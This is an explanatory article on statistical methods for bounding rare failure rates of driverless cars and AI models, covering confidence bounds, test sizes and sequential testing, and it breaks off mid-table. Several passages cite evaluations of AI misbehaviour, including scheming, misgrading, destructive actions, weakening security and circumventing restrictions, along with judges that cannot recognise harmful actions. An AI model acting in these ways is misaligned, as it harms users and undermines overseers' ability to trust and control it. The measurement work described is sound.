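# Sampling designs for estimating rare-failure rates of autonomous systems and AI models

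## What is being estimated when rare failures are tested for?

Rare-failure testing is the branch of reliability statistics that deals with systems whose failures are too uncommon to observe in large numbers. A driverless car may cover millions of miles between serious crashes, and a language model may give thousands of harmless answers before a dangerous one. Testers see only a small part of the use that such a system will eventually get. From that part they infer how often the system fails, or at least how high the rate could plausibly be (a confidence bound). The result depends on what they count, what they divide by, and which of several risks they want to measure.

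### Failure, exposure and the choice of unit

A failure is any event that the tester decides to count as one. For a car, it might be a crash that injures someone or a crash that the police record, and the choice changes the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, cites an earlier comparison between human drivers and Waymo's driverless taxis over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's rate was 80% below the human rate for crashes with any reported injury, but 55% below it for police-reported crashes.

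The measured failure rate of a language model also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each of several models and passed them to a judge, the person, rule or model that labels each output as a failure or not. When only harmful text counted, Google's small Gemma 3N model failed in 5.4% of answers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%. When answers that the model should have refused to give also counted, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%. When gibberish counted too, Gemma stayed at 19.5% and GPT-OSS rose to 7.8%. Gemma's rate was higher under every definition, but it was about four times GPT-OSS's rate under the first, eleven times under the second and two and a half times under the third.

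Exposure is the amount of use over which the tester counts failures, measured in miles, hours, trips, queries, or rollouts (a rollout is one complete run of a model on one prompt or task). The failure rate is the expected number of defined failures per unit of exposure. Road safety researchers usually write this relation as number of crashes = rate × exposure, as in *Identifying and improving exposure measures* (2008). A crash count alone is therefore not enough to calculate a rate. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that US federal crash data do not include miles or hours of operation, so researchers cannot use them to calculate or compare rates.

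Exposure is the number of opportunities for a failure to occur. The traffic-safety researcher Ezra Hauer treated each unit of exposure as a trial that either ends in an accident or does not. This definition is harder to apply in practice. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts* lists ten measures in use for pedestrians and cyclists alone, including trips, person-miles, person-hours, streets crossed and the census population. It also raises the question of whether a pedestrian on a pavement well away from traffic is exposed at all.

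The choice between these units affects how systems compare. Suppose two fleets each have two crashes in a million miles, but one makes two-mile trips and the other twenty-mile trips. Their crash rates per mile are equal, but the second fleet has ten times as many crashes per trip (40 per million trips against 4). The same problem arises when comparing human drivers, so *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* divides the same fatal crashes by trips, by miles and by travel time. The choice can change which group appears most dangerous. In the literature that *Needs for International Benchmarking of Road Safety Management* reviews, young drivers have the higher fatality risk per driver, while some studies that divide by distance find the highest risk among older people.

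A chatbot's failure rate can be measured per message, conversation, task or user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For signs of heightened emotional attachment, the rates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are rates of distress among users, not of failures by the model, but the choice of unit affects failure rates in the same way, because a user who sends many messages in a week is counted if just one is flagged.

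The failure rate also depends on which messages are counted. Most messages to a chatbot give it no opportunity to explain how to make a poison. If one message in 10,000 asks for this, and the model answers one in 100 of those dangerously, the failure rate is one in 100 per relevant message and one in a million per message overall. Both rates are correct, so anyone who quotes one has to specify which it is.

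Finally, a failure rate depends on the conditions of use, meaning the distribution of roads, users, prompts and tasks that the system will meet once deployed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions from its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. The conditions of use also include the model's settings. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS failed on about 8% of answers with the randomness of its output set to zero, and on about 3% with it set fairly high.

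### Three targets

"How risky is it?" can mean at least three things, and a test that answers one of them may be useless for another.

The average failure rate, p, is the expected number of failures per use in deployment. If p(x) is the chance of failure on input x, then p is the average of p(x) over the distribution of inputs in deployment. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* frames catastrophic AI behaviour this way, as the probability that a model acts catastrophically on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Insurers want this number, and so does anyone comparing an autonomous vehicle with human drivers.

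The chance of at least one failure in N uses matters more where a single failure would be intolerable. One use passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all N pass safely with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). If p is 10^-6, or one failure in a million uses, that chance is 0.1% in a thousand uses, about 10% in 100,000, 63% in a million and 95% in three million.

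*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of ChatGPT, which receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* dates that figure to mid-2025. If each message has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure (p = 10^-6), the expected number of failures is about 2,500 a day, or roughly one every 35 seconds. Yet a tester who tried 100,000 messages before release would have had a 90% chance of finding no failures.

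The risk on the worst input is the largest value of p(x). It matters when someone is looking for that input, or has found it and can reuse it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls p(x) the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a fixed prompt produces the failure in a single response. The paper defines "worst-query risk" as the highest elicitation probability among n prompts drawn from the conditions of use, so it tends to rise as n grows. If the worst prompt produces the failure 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of producing the failure at least once, however low the average rate is.

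Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. This share differs from the average rate. Small probabilities add up over many prompts, so a model could fail regularly even if no prompt were above the threshold. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the chance of at least one harmful output became high even when no individual prompt was likely to produce one.

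### Two layers of chance

Most of the randomness an autonomous vehicle faces comes from its surroundings, such as a child behind a parked van, low sun, or a driver who runs a red light. The software may have some randomness of its own, but for most purposes the uncertainty is about which situation the vehicle will encounter next.

Whether a language model fails can depend on both the prompt it receives and the output it samples. The model picks each successive piece of text at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) hold the input fixed and ask how often the output goes wrong. They distinguish this from research on failures that arise from variation across inputs.

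The average rate combines the two layers, so models with the same average can differ greatly in how their failures are spread across prompts. A model that fails with probability 0.001 on each prompt has an average rate of 0.001, and so does a model that always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. If every use draws a fresh prompt from the conditions of use, the two models also have the same chance of at least one failure in N uses. But the probability of failure on the worst single prompt is 0.001 for the first model and 1 for the second.

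The difference also affects what a test can find. Suppose a tester picks 100 prompts at random and runs each 1,000 times, for a total of 100,000 outputs. The first model will produce about 100 failures. The second will produce none in nine tests out of ten, because the tester will have missed the bad prompts, and repeating the good ones can't reveal them.

Milder versions of this contrast occur in ordinary evaluations. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set had word problems about simple tables, and the other had questions about the validity of logical arguments. On the table problems, the models' results varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to the next, than they did on the logic questions.

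### Two models for counting, and what they assume

Where use comes in separate trials, such as queries or rollouts, the standard model for the number of failures is the binomial. It gives the probability of exactly k failures in N trials as

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

The average number of failures is Np. For rare failures, the standard deviation is close to the square root of Np, so the 2,500 daily failures in the ChatGPT example should vary by about 50 from day to day.

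Miles and hours do not divide naturally into trials. For them the usual choice is the Poisson model, which needs only a rate λ per unit of exposure and the total exposure E:

P(k) = e^(−λE) × (λE)^k / k!.

In the Poisson model, the expected number of failures is λE, the failure rate times the exposure. A vehicle with a rate of 0.2 serious crashes per million miles averages two in 10 million miles, but it has a 14% chance of having none and a 5% chance of having five or more. The binomial model approaches the Poisson when N is very large and p is very small, so the two give nearly the same answers for rare failures.

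Both models assume independent trials, a constant rate, correct labels, and a sample drawn from the conditions of use.

Failures are not independent when they share a cause. For example, one software fault can affect every car in a fleet in the same week. Broadwater, who uses the binomial model, calls independence a practical approximation and warns that shared model state or temporary server effects may link one answer to another. The calculated uncertainty is then too small. Such links don't change the average number of failures, but they do change how much the number varies. An average of 2,500 failures a day could mean 2,500 every day, or none for 29 days and 75,000 on the thirtieth.

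A constant rate means that failures grow in proportion to exposure, so the second thousand miles carries the same risk as the first. This is a strong assumption for any system that its maker keeps updating. A single rate can still describe a car that drives partly on motorways and partly in city centres, but only while the mix of driving stays the same.

Accurate labelling matters more as failures get rarer. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a true failure, and the judge catches all of those but also wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000. Among 10,000 outputs it will flag about eleven, ten of them wrongly, so the estimated rate will be about eleven times the true rate. OpenAI describes this problem in its own measurements and compares it to screening for a rare disease. Using human experts does not remove the problem, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another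 only 71–77% of the time. A judge can also miss failures, and missing half of them halves the estimate. Alignment Research Center considers a worse case, in which a capable model takes harmful actions that a weaker judge has no chance of recognising.

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model and that people may use it in new settings. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such shifts, deliberate or accidental, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. The assumption of a shared distribution is the hardest to check before release because the conditions of use do not exist yet.

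### Ways of drawing a sample

A simple random sample gives every case in the conditions of use the same chance of selection, as when a company picks logged queries by random number. For a stratified sample, the tester sorts the cases into groups and draws a chosen number from each. Broadwater's test set was stratified, with five prompts from each of eighteen risk categories.

A convenience sample consists of cases that were easy to get, such as the trips of people who volunteered for a trial, and no case in it has a known chance of selection. An adversarial sample comes from searching for inputs that make the system fail, which is called red-teaming.

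To get a reweighted sample, the tester draws from a distribution altered to make failures more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 100 times as likely as in real use, a failure on that input counts as one hundredth of a failure. Importance sampling, the standard method of this type, began in fields far from language models. Yang and colleagues apply it to language models by changing the model's internal weights until the failure is frequent enough to count.

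## What does a test with no failures, or very few, show?

A test with no failures rules out high failure rates, but not low ones. If p is the failure rate, the chance that n independent trials all pass, (1 − p)^n, is close to 1 whenever p is much smaller than 1/n. A test of 2,800 trials will have no failures about 76% of the time if the true rate is one in 10,000, and about 97% of the time if it is one in 100,000. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that if a model's output is rare enough, an estimate from direct sampling will almost certainly be zero.

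### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the tester asks how large p would have to be before a clean result became surprising. The usual convention treats a chance of 5% as surprising. So the tester sets

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which 95% of n-trial tests would produce at least one failure. At any higher rate, more than 95% of them would.

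There is a simple approximation. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A hundred such trials give a bound of about 3%, and a million give a bound of about three in a million. Showing that the rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For the rate of road deaths with human drivers, that is about 275 million miles without a death.

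The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths or complications in their operations. The rule is slightly too cautious in small samples. After 10 clean trials, 3/n gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound for samples of three or more.

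The 3 in the rule of three becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula over the rule of three for small early trials, because researchers may want a confidence level other than 95%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/2800), or 0.107%, and the rule of three gives the same figure to three decimal places. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from zero to about one failure in 935 rollouts. Someone who ran a million such tasks a day could expect anything from no failures to about 1,070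 a day. These figures assume that the rollouts are independent and that the judge misses no failures.

### Bounds after a few failures

The same reasoning works when the test does produce failures. The tester looks for the rate at which k or fewer failures in n trials would have only a 5% chance:

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = 0.05,

where each term comes from the binomial formula. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure bound. For other values, as Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains, software can read the answer from a beta distribution: the bound is the 95th percentile of the distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

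A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit after n trials with no failures is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for a one-sided limit. For 2,800 rollouts with no failures, the two-sided upper limit is 0.13%. Both limits are labelled "95%", so a reader comparing two reports has to check which one each report uses.

For tests measured in miles or hours, the exact Poisson interval, which Garwood published in 1936, serves the same purpose. The tester finds the expected number of failures, m, for which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%, then divides m by the miles or hours tested.

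| Failures seen | Observed rate in 2,800 rollouts | 95% upper bound on that rate (Clopper–Pearson) | 95% upper bound on expected failures (exact Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.107% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.036% | 0.169% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 0.107% | 0.277% | 7.75 |
| 10 | 0.357% | 0.605% | 16.96 |

A fleet with three serious crashes in 10 million miles has an observed rate of 0.3 per million miles and an upper bound of 7.75/10, or about 0.78 per million. The first failure raises the bound by less than 60%, so a long test is still useful after one failure. As failures accumulate, the bound falls from 4.7 times the observed rate after one failure to 1.7 times after ten.

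Statisticians call these methods exact because their 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Thulin calculates that the two-sided exact interval is on average about 1/n longer than the best approximate ones. One extra failure in n trials would raise the observed rate by the same amount, which is trivial for a common event but not for a rare one. Some regulators require exact intervals anyway.

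### Why ordinary error bars fail

Most published error bars rely on the normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no failures, p̂ and the part after the ± sign are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the system never fails. With one failure in 2,800, it runs from −0.03% to 0.11%. The lower end is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative, and the upper end is about half the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.20%.

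Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They simulated 80,000 test results, from tests of 3 to 100 questions, for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper–Pearson too wide and recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximate method that works much better in small samples, or a simple Bayesian interval.

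Their simulated models had accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and rare failures are a much harder case. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) calculates that with 600 trials and a true rate of one in 1,000, the normal interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time, because 55% of such tests have no failures and so give an interval of zero width. With 2,400 trials and a true rate of one in 10,000, the figure is 21%. So a few hundred data points, or even a few thousand, do not make the normal interval reliable when failures are rare. Its reliability depends on the expected number of failures, np, which one common rule of thumb says should be at least 5 or 10.

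One reason to prefer Clopper–Pearson to Wilson for a safety claim is that Wilson's upper bound after a clean test is slightly too low, which makes the system look safer than it is. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 2.7/n. If the true rate is just above that, the system passes all n trials 6.7% of the time, more often than the nominal 5%.

### The cost of precision

An upper bound may be enough to approve a system, but insurers and planners usually need an estimate. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error r, which for small p is about 1/√(np). Rearranging,

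n ≈ 1/(p r²).

For a rate of one in 100,000 and a relative standard error of 10%, n is 1/(10^-5 × 0.01), or 10 million trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number for a model that is right 99.999% of the time. An interval of plus or minus one standard error contains the true rate only about two-thirds of the time. McGrath and Burke calculate that a 95% interval of plus or minus 10% requires 1.96² times as many trials, or about 38 million.

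Since np is the expected number of failures, the formula also means the tester needs about 1/r² failures, however rare they are. That is four failures for a relative error of 50%, 100 for 10% and 10,000 for 1%. A system that fails a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many trials to reach the same relative error. McGrath and Burke suggest aiming for a 95% margin of error between 10% and 50% of the failure rate, because a tighter margin soon requires an impractical number of trials.

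The formula contains p, which the tester does not yet know. A tester who guesses that p is one in 10,000 when it is actually one in 100,000 will plan a test with a tenth of the trials needed, and the relative error will be about three times as large as intended.

### Why comparing two systems costs more

Showing that one system is safer than another takes even more data, because both failure rates are uncertain. The variance of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances, as Bowyer and colleagues explain. With n trials on each system and small rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is about √((p₁ + p₂)/n).

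Suppose an old system fails 10 times per million uses and a new one 5 times. A tester could show that the new system's rate is below 10 per million with 300,000 trials, provided that none of them failed. The new system would manage that only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of success, the tester needs about 2 million trials and must allow for some failures. If the old system's rate is also unknown, the requirement at the same confidence level is

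n ≈ 6.2 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

for each system, or about 3.7 million trials on each. If the new system is only 10% better, at 9 failures per million against 10, that becomes nearly 120 million on each. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers face the same cost.

It is easy to read too much into small failure counts. Suppose two systems get equal exposure, and one has three failures while the other has none. If their true failure rates were equal, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either system, so the chance of all three occurring in the first would be one in eight. That chance would drop below 5% only with at least five failures against none.

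Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem with a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and they counted a failure whenever it wrote a plain comparison instead. In 2,000 rollouts, the original and the retrained model would each typically show no failures, so both would get the same bound of 0.15% and the test could not show whether the training had helped. Separating the two rates took a few hundred thousand rollouts in total. They required 95% intervals that did not overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly and takes about twice the data when the two standard errors are similar.

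Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed to compare them, because the tester analyses the difference on each prompt and the shared difficulty cancels out. When failures are rare, the reduction is small unless the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if many testers ran the same kind of test and each calculated a bound, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. It does not follow that this particular system's rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound, let alone that the system is safe.

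That probability also depends on how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Suppose the o4-mini model's true rate had to be either 0.15%, which is above the bound, or 0.001%, which is far below it. If experience with similar models suggested a 95% chance of the higher rate before the test, that chance is still 23% after 2,800 rollouts without a failure. If the chance was only 10% before the test, it falls to 0.2% with the same data and the same bound.

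To make a direct probability statement, the tester has to state those starting beliefs, which statisticians call a prior. The result is a credible interval, and Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread confidence intervals as credible intervals. But with zero failures, the credible interval depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%, almost exactly the same as the rule of three. Another standard "uninformative" prior gives about 1.1%. A prior based on the old agent's known rate of 0.15% gives 0.11%. This last limit may well be the most reasonable, but someone who doubts that the new agent resembles the old one has no reason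 to accept it.

A confidence bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected one baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while an estimate based on expert opinion about the test gave 5.3%. The rule understated the danger because it set the false-positive rate high, which makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that were never seen in trials, which can make them look more common than they are.

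Reports on AI models often give only the observed share of failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a table of misaligned actions in simulated workplaces that lists 0.0% for destructive actions, weakening security and circumventing restrictions. Reichherzer and colleagues object to this kind of reporting, arguing that "zero is not a rate". Zero failures in 300 rollouts leaves open a true failure rate of up to 1%, while zero in 30,000 leaves open only rates up to 0.01%. Because of rounding, 0.0% can also mean a few failures in a very large test.

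How much a result of zero failures shows also depends on the failure rate it is compared with. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, weakened security in 8.1% of cases. If Astra had the same rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 rollouts would be about 1 in 5,000, so a zero would be strong evidence of improvement. But Sol circumvented restrictions in only 0.4% of cases, and a model with that rate would complete 300 rollouts without a failure 30% of the time.

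OpenAI warns that a result of zero in another of its tests, which planted forbidden shortcuts in very hard hacking tasks, does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. A confidence bound accounts for sample size, but not for this limitation or for failures that nobody looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

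### Stopping, looking and restarting

All the bounds so far assume that the tester chose the size of the test without regard to its results, for example by ending the trial on a planned date. Ending a trial because the results currently look good violates this assumption.

Checking the bound repeatedly does no harm if the tester abandons the test at the first failure. The bound can then fall below the true rate p only if the system passes its first 3/p trials, and the chance of that is 5% however often the tester checks. The chance of error is higher if the tester continues after a failure and waits for the bound to fall again. If the tester recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every trial and continues through as many as five failures, the chance that the bound is too low at some point rises to about 13%. If the test can go on forever, the chance is 100%. A tester who is free to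 stop at any of those points can report the lowest bound.

Patching a failure and restarting the count can be worse. Suppose a developer wants 2,800 clean rollouts in a row, but the patches do nothing. If the true failure rate is 0.107%, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. On average, the developer will need about 18,000 rollouts, including 19 failures, to get the clean run. The final 2,800 look like the published result above, but the full record shows that the failure rate has not changed.

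A patch that works changes the system, so the old version's failures and successes provide little evidence about the new version, which needs a test of its own. The developer also has to account for having had several chances to pass. One way is to divide the 5% allowance for error among the versions, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, 0.625% to the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To reach a bound of p, the first version then needs 3.7/p clean trials, the second 4.4/p and the third 5.1/p, which is a modest increase each time.

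### Sequential tests and confidence sequences

Clinical trials have long needed rules for checking data as they arrive. The protocol in *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, for a trial in multiple sclerosis, set thresholds in advance. Two serious adverse events among the first 13 to 27 patients would trigger a review, as would ten among the first 158 to 177. At each threshold, the probability that the true rate exceeds 4% reaches 90%, assuming a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Stopping early because results look good needs a separate safeguard against error, which this rule does not provide.

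Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a tester check after each trial whether the results are good enough to accept the system. The tester picks an unacceptable rate, say 0.1%, and a hoped-for rate, say 0.01%. After each trial, the tester divides the probability of the results so far under the hoped-for rate by their probability under the unacceptable rate. Each success raises this ratio by about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. The tester accepts the system if the ratio ever reaches 20.

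The ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is 0.1%, the expected ratio after the next trial equals the current ratio, and if the true rate is higher, the expected ratio is below the current one. A gambler who starts a fair game with one pound has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. So the chance of ever accepting an unacceptable system is at most 5%, even if the tester checks the ratio after every trial.

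In this example, the system passes after 3,327 trials without a failure, about 11% more than the 2,995 required by the fixed test. In return, the tester can check the results at any time and continue after a failure, though each failure adds about 2,560 trials to the requirement.

A confidence sequence extends this idea by running a similar test against every possible failure rate at once, rather than against one unacceptable rate. The upper bound at any moment is the highest rate not yet rejected. With at least 95% probability, the true rate stays within the resulting limits throughout the test, so the bound remains valid whatever the reason for stopping.

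The width of the confidence sequence depends on how the tester spreads the bets over possible true rates, which has to be decided before seeing the data. If the tester spreads them evenly from 0 to 100%, 2,800 rollouts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.39%, more than three times the fixed-sample figure. If the tester puts most of the bets on rates below about one in 1,000, the bound is 0.15%. A poor choice loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Since the method assumes one constant rate, a patched system still needs a new sequence with its own share of the 5% error probability.

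## How much testing would be needed before release?

When the failure rate must be very low, the rule of three can require a failure-free test that lasts longer than any developer could wait. Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before developers of driverless cars did.

### Flight software

By 1990, some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. Two papers published in 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could confirm such a rate for software.

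In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

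Even if a program keeps improving as developers find and fix bugs, testing it until it meets the aviation standard could take impractically long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time by projecting the improvement forward in data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failure per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the experiment's six programs, the equivalent wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

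The testing time depends on how often the system receives inputs. A flight-control computer receives ten or more a second. If a system instead received one a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take only 1.3 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on the other 1993 paper, their own. In it they complained that certifiers demanded a tiny failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted evidence of good engineering practice instead. They also considered combining test results with other evidence, such as the use of backup software, and concluded that the combined evidence often fell short by several orders of magnitude. Later writers credited them with claiming a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood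 and Strigini reject this because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the judge of the results are reliable.

### The RAND study of driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much testing driverless cars would need. Their benchmark was the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

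That test is the shortest possible because it allows no deaths. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Showing that the car is safer than human drivers takes about as long. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the car's true rate, the number of miles is

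n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + z)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where z sets the chance that the test will detect the difference. For a car that is 20% safer, a 50% chance of success (z = 0) takes 5 billion miles, or about 225 years. An 80% chance (z = 0.842) takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. If the car is only 5% safer, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing for their rates takes far fewer miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95% confidence, with the driving time for 100 cars in brackets.

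| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

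In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the software-safety researcher Peter Bishop (2016) replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that 100 cars could cover the required million or so miles in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Counting crashes works as a measure of deaths only if driverless cars' crashes are about as likely to kill as human drivers' crashes. The test would also have to be free of crashes, and Google's cars had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles.

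Testing takes less time as the fleet grows. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a RAND commentary by Kalra, calculates that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But putting 10,000 driverless cars on public roads is already a large release. A smaller fleet would take longer, and human driving may become safer in the meantime. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that was as safe as human drivers at the start of a long test could be less safe than them by the end.

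### Using what is already known

The RAND calculation uses no knowledge of the car from before the test. Developers usually have some, from simulations, similar systems, or a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly. Bayesian updating combines this knowledge with the test results.

The assessor's prior gives a probability to each possible failure rate x. After n miles without a failure, the assessor multiplies each probability by (1 − x)^n, the chance that a car with that rate would complete the test without a failure. This removes most of the probability from high rates but almost none from very low rates. The assessor then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives the updated probabilities.

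If every failure rate is treated as equally likely before testing, the requirement is again 275 million miles. Under the same assumption, after n miles without a failure, the chance of driving another m miles without one is about n/(n + m), so a car that has driven a million miles safely has about an even chance of driving the next million safely. As with the X-ray contrast agent, the other standard prior gives a lower requirement, about 176 million miles, even though it adds no information about the car.

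A group at City, University of London and colleagues elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the RAND problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, with a death rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10^-10 per mile. Before road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the engineers have met this goal. The assessor needs to show only the much weaker claim that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile.

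If the test has no deaths, the least favourable prior has just two possible rates. It puts all of θ at exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a much more dangerous car would probably reveal itself in the test. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are

[θ/(1 − θ)] × e^(n(p − ε)).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so

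n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))]/(p − ε).

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Starting odds | Miles needed without a death | Years for 100 cars |
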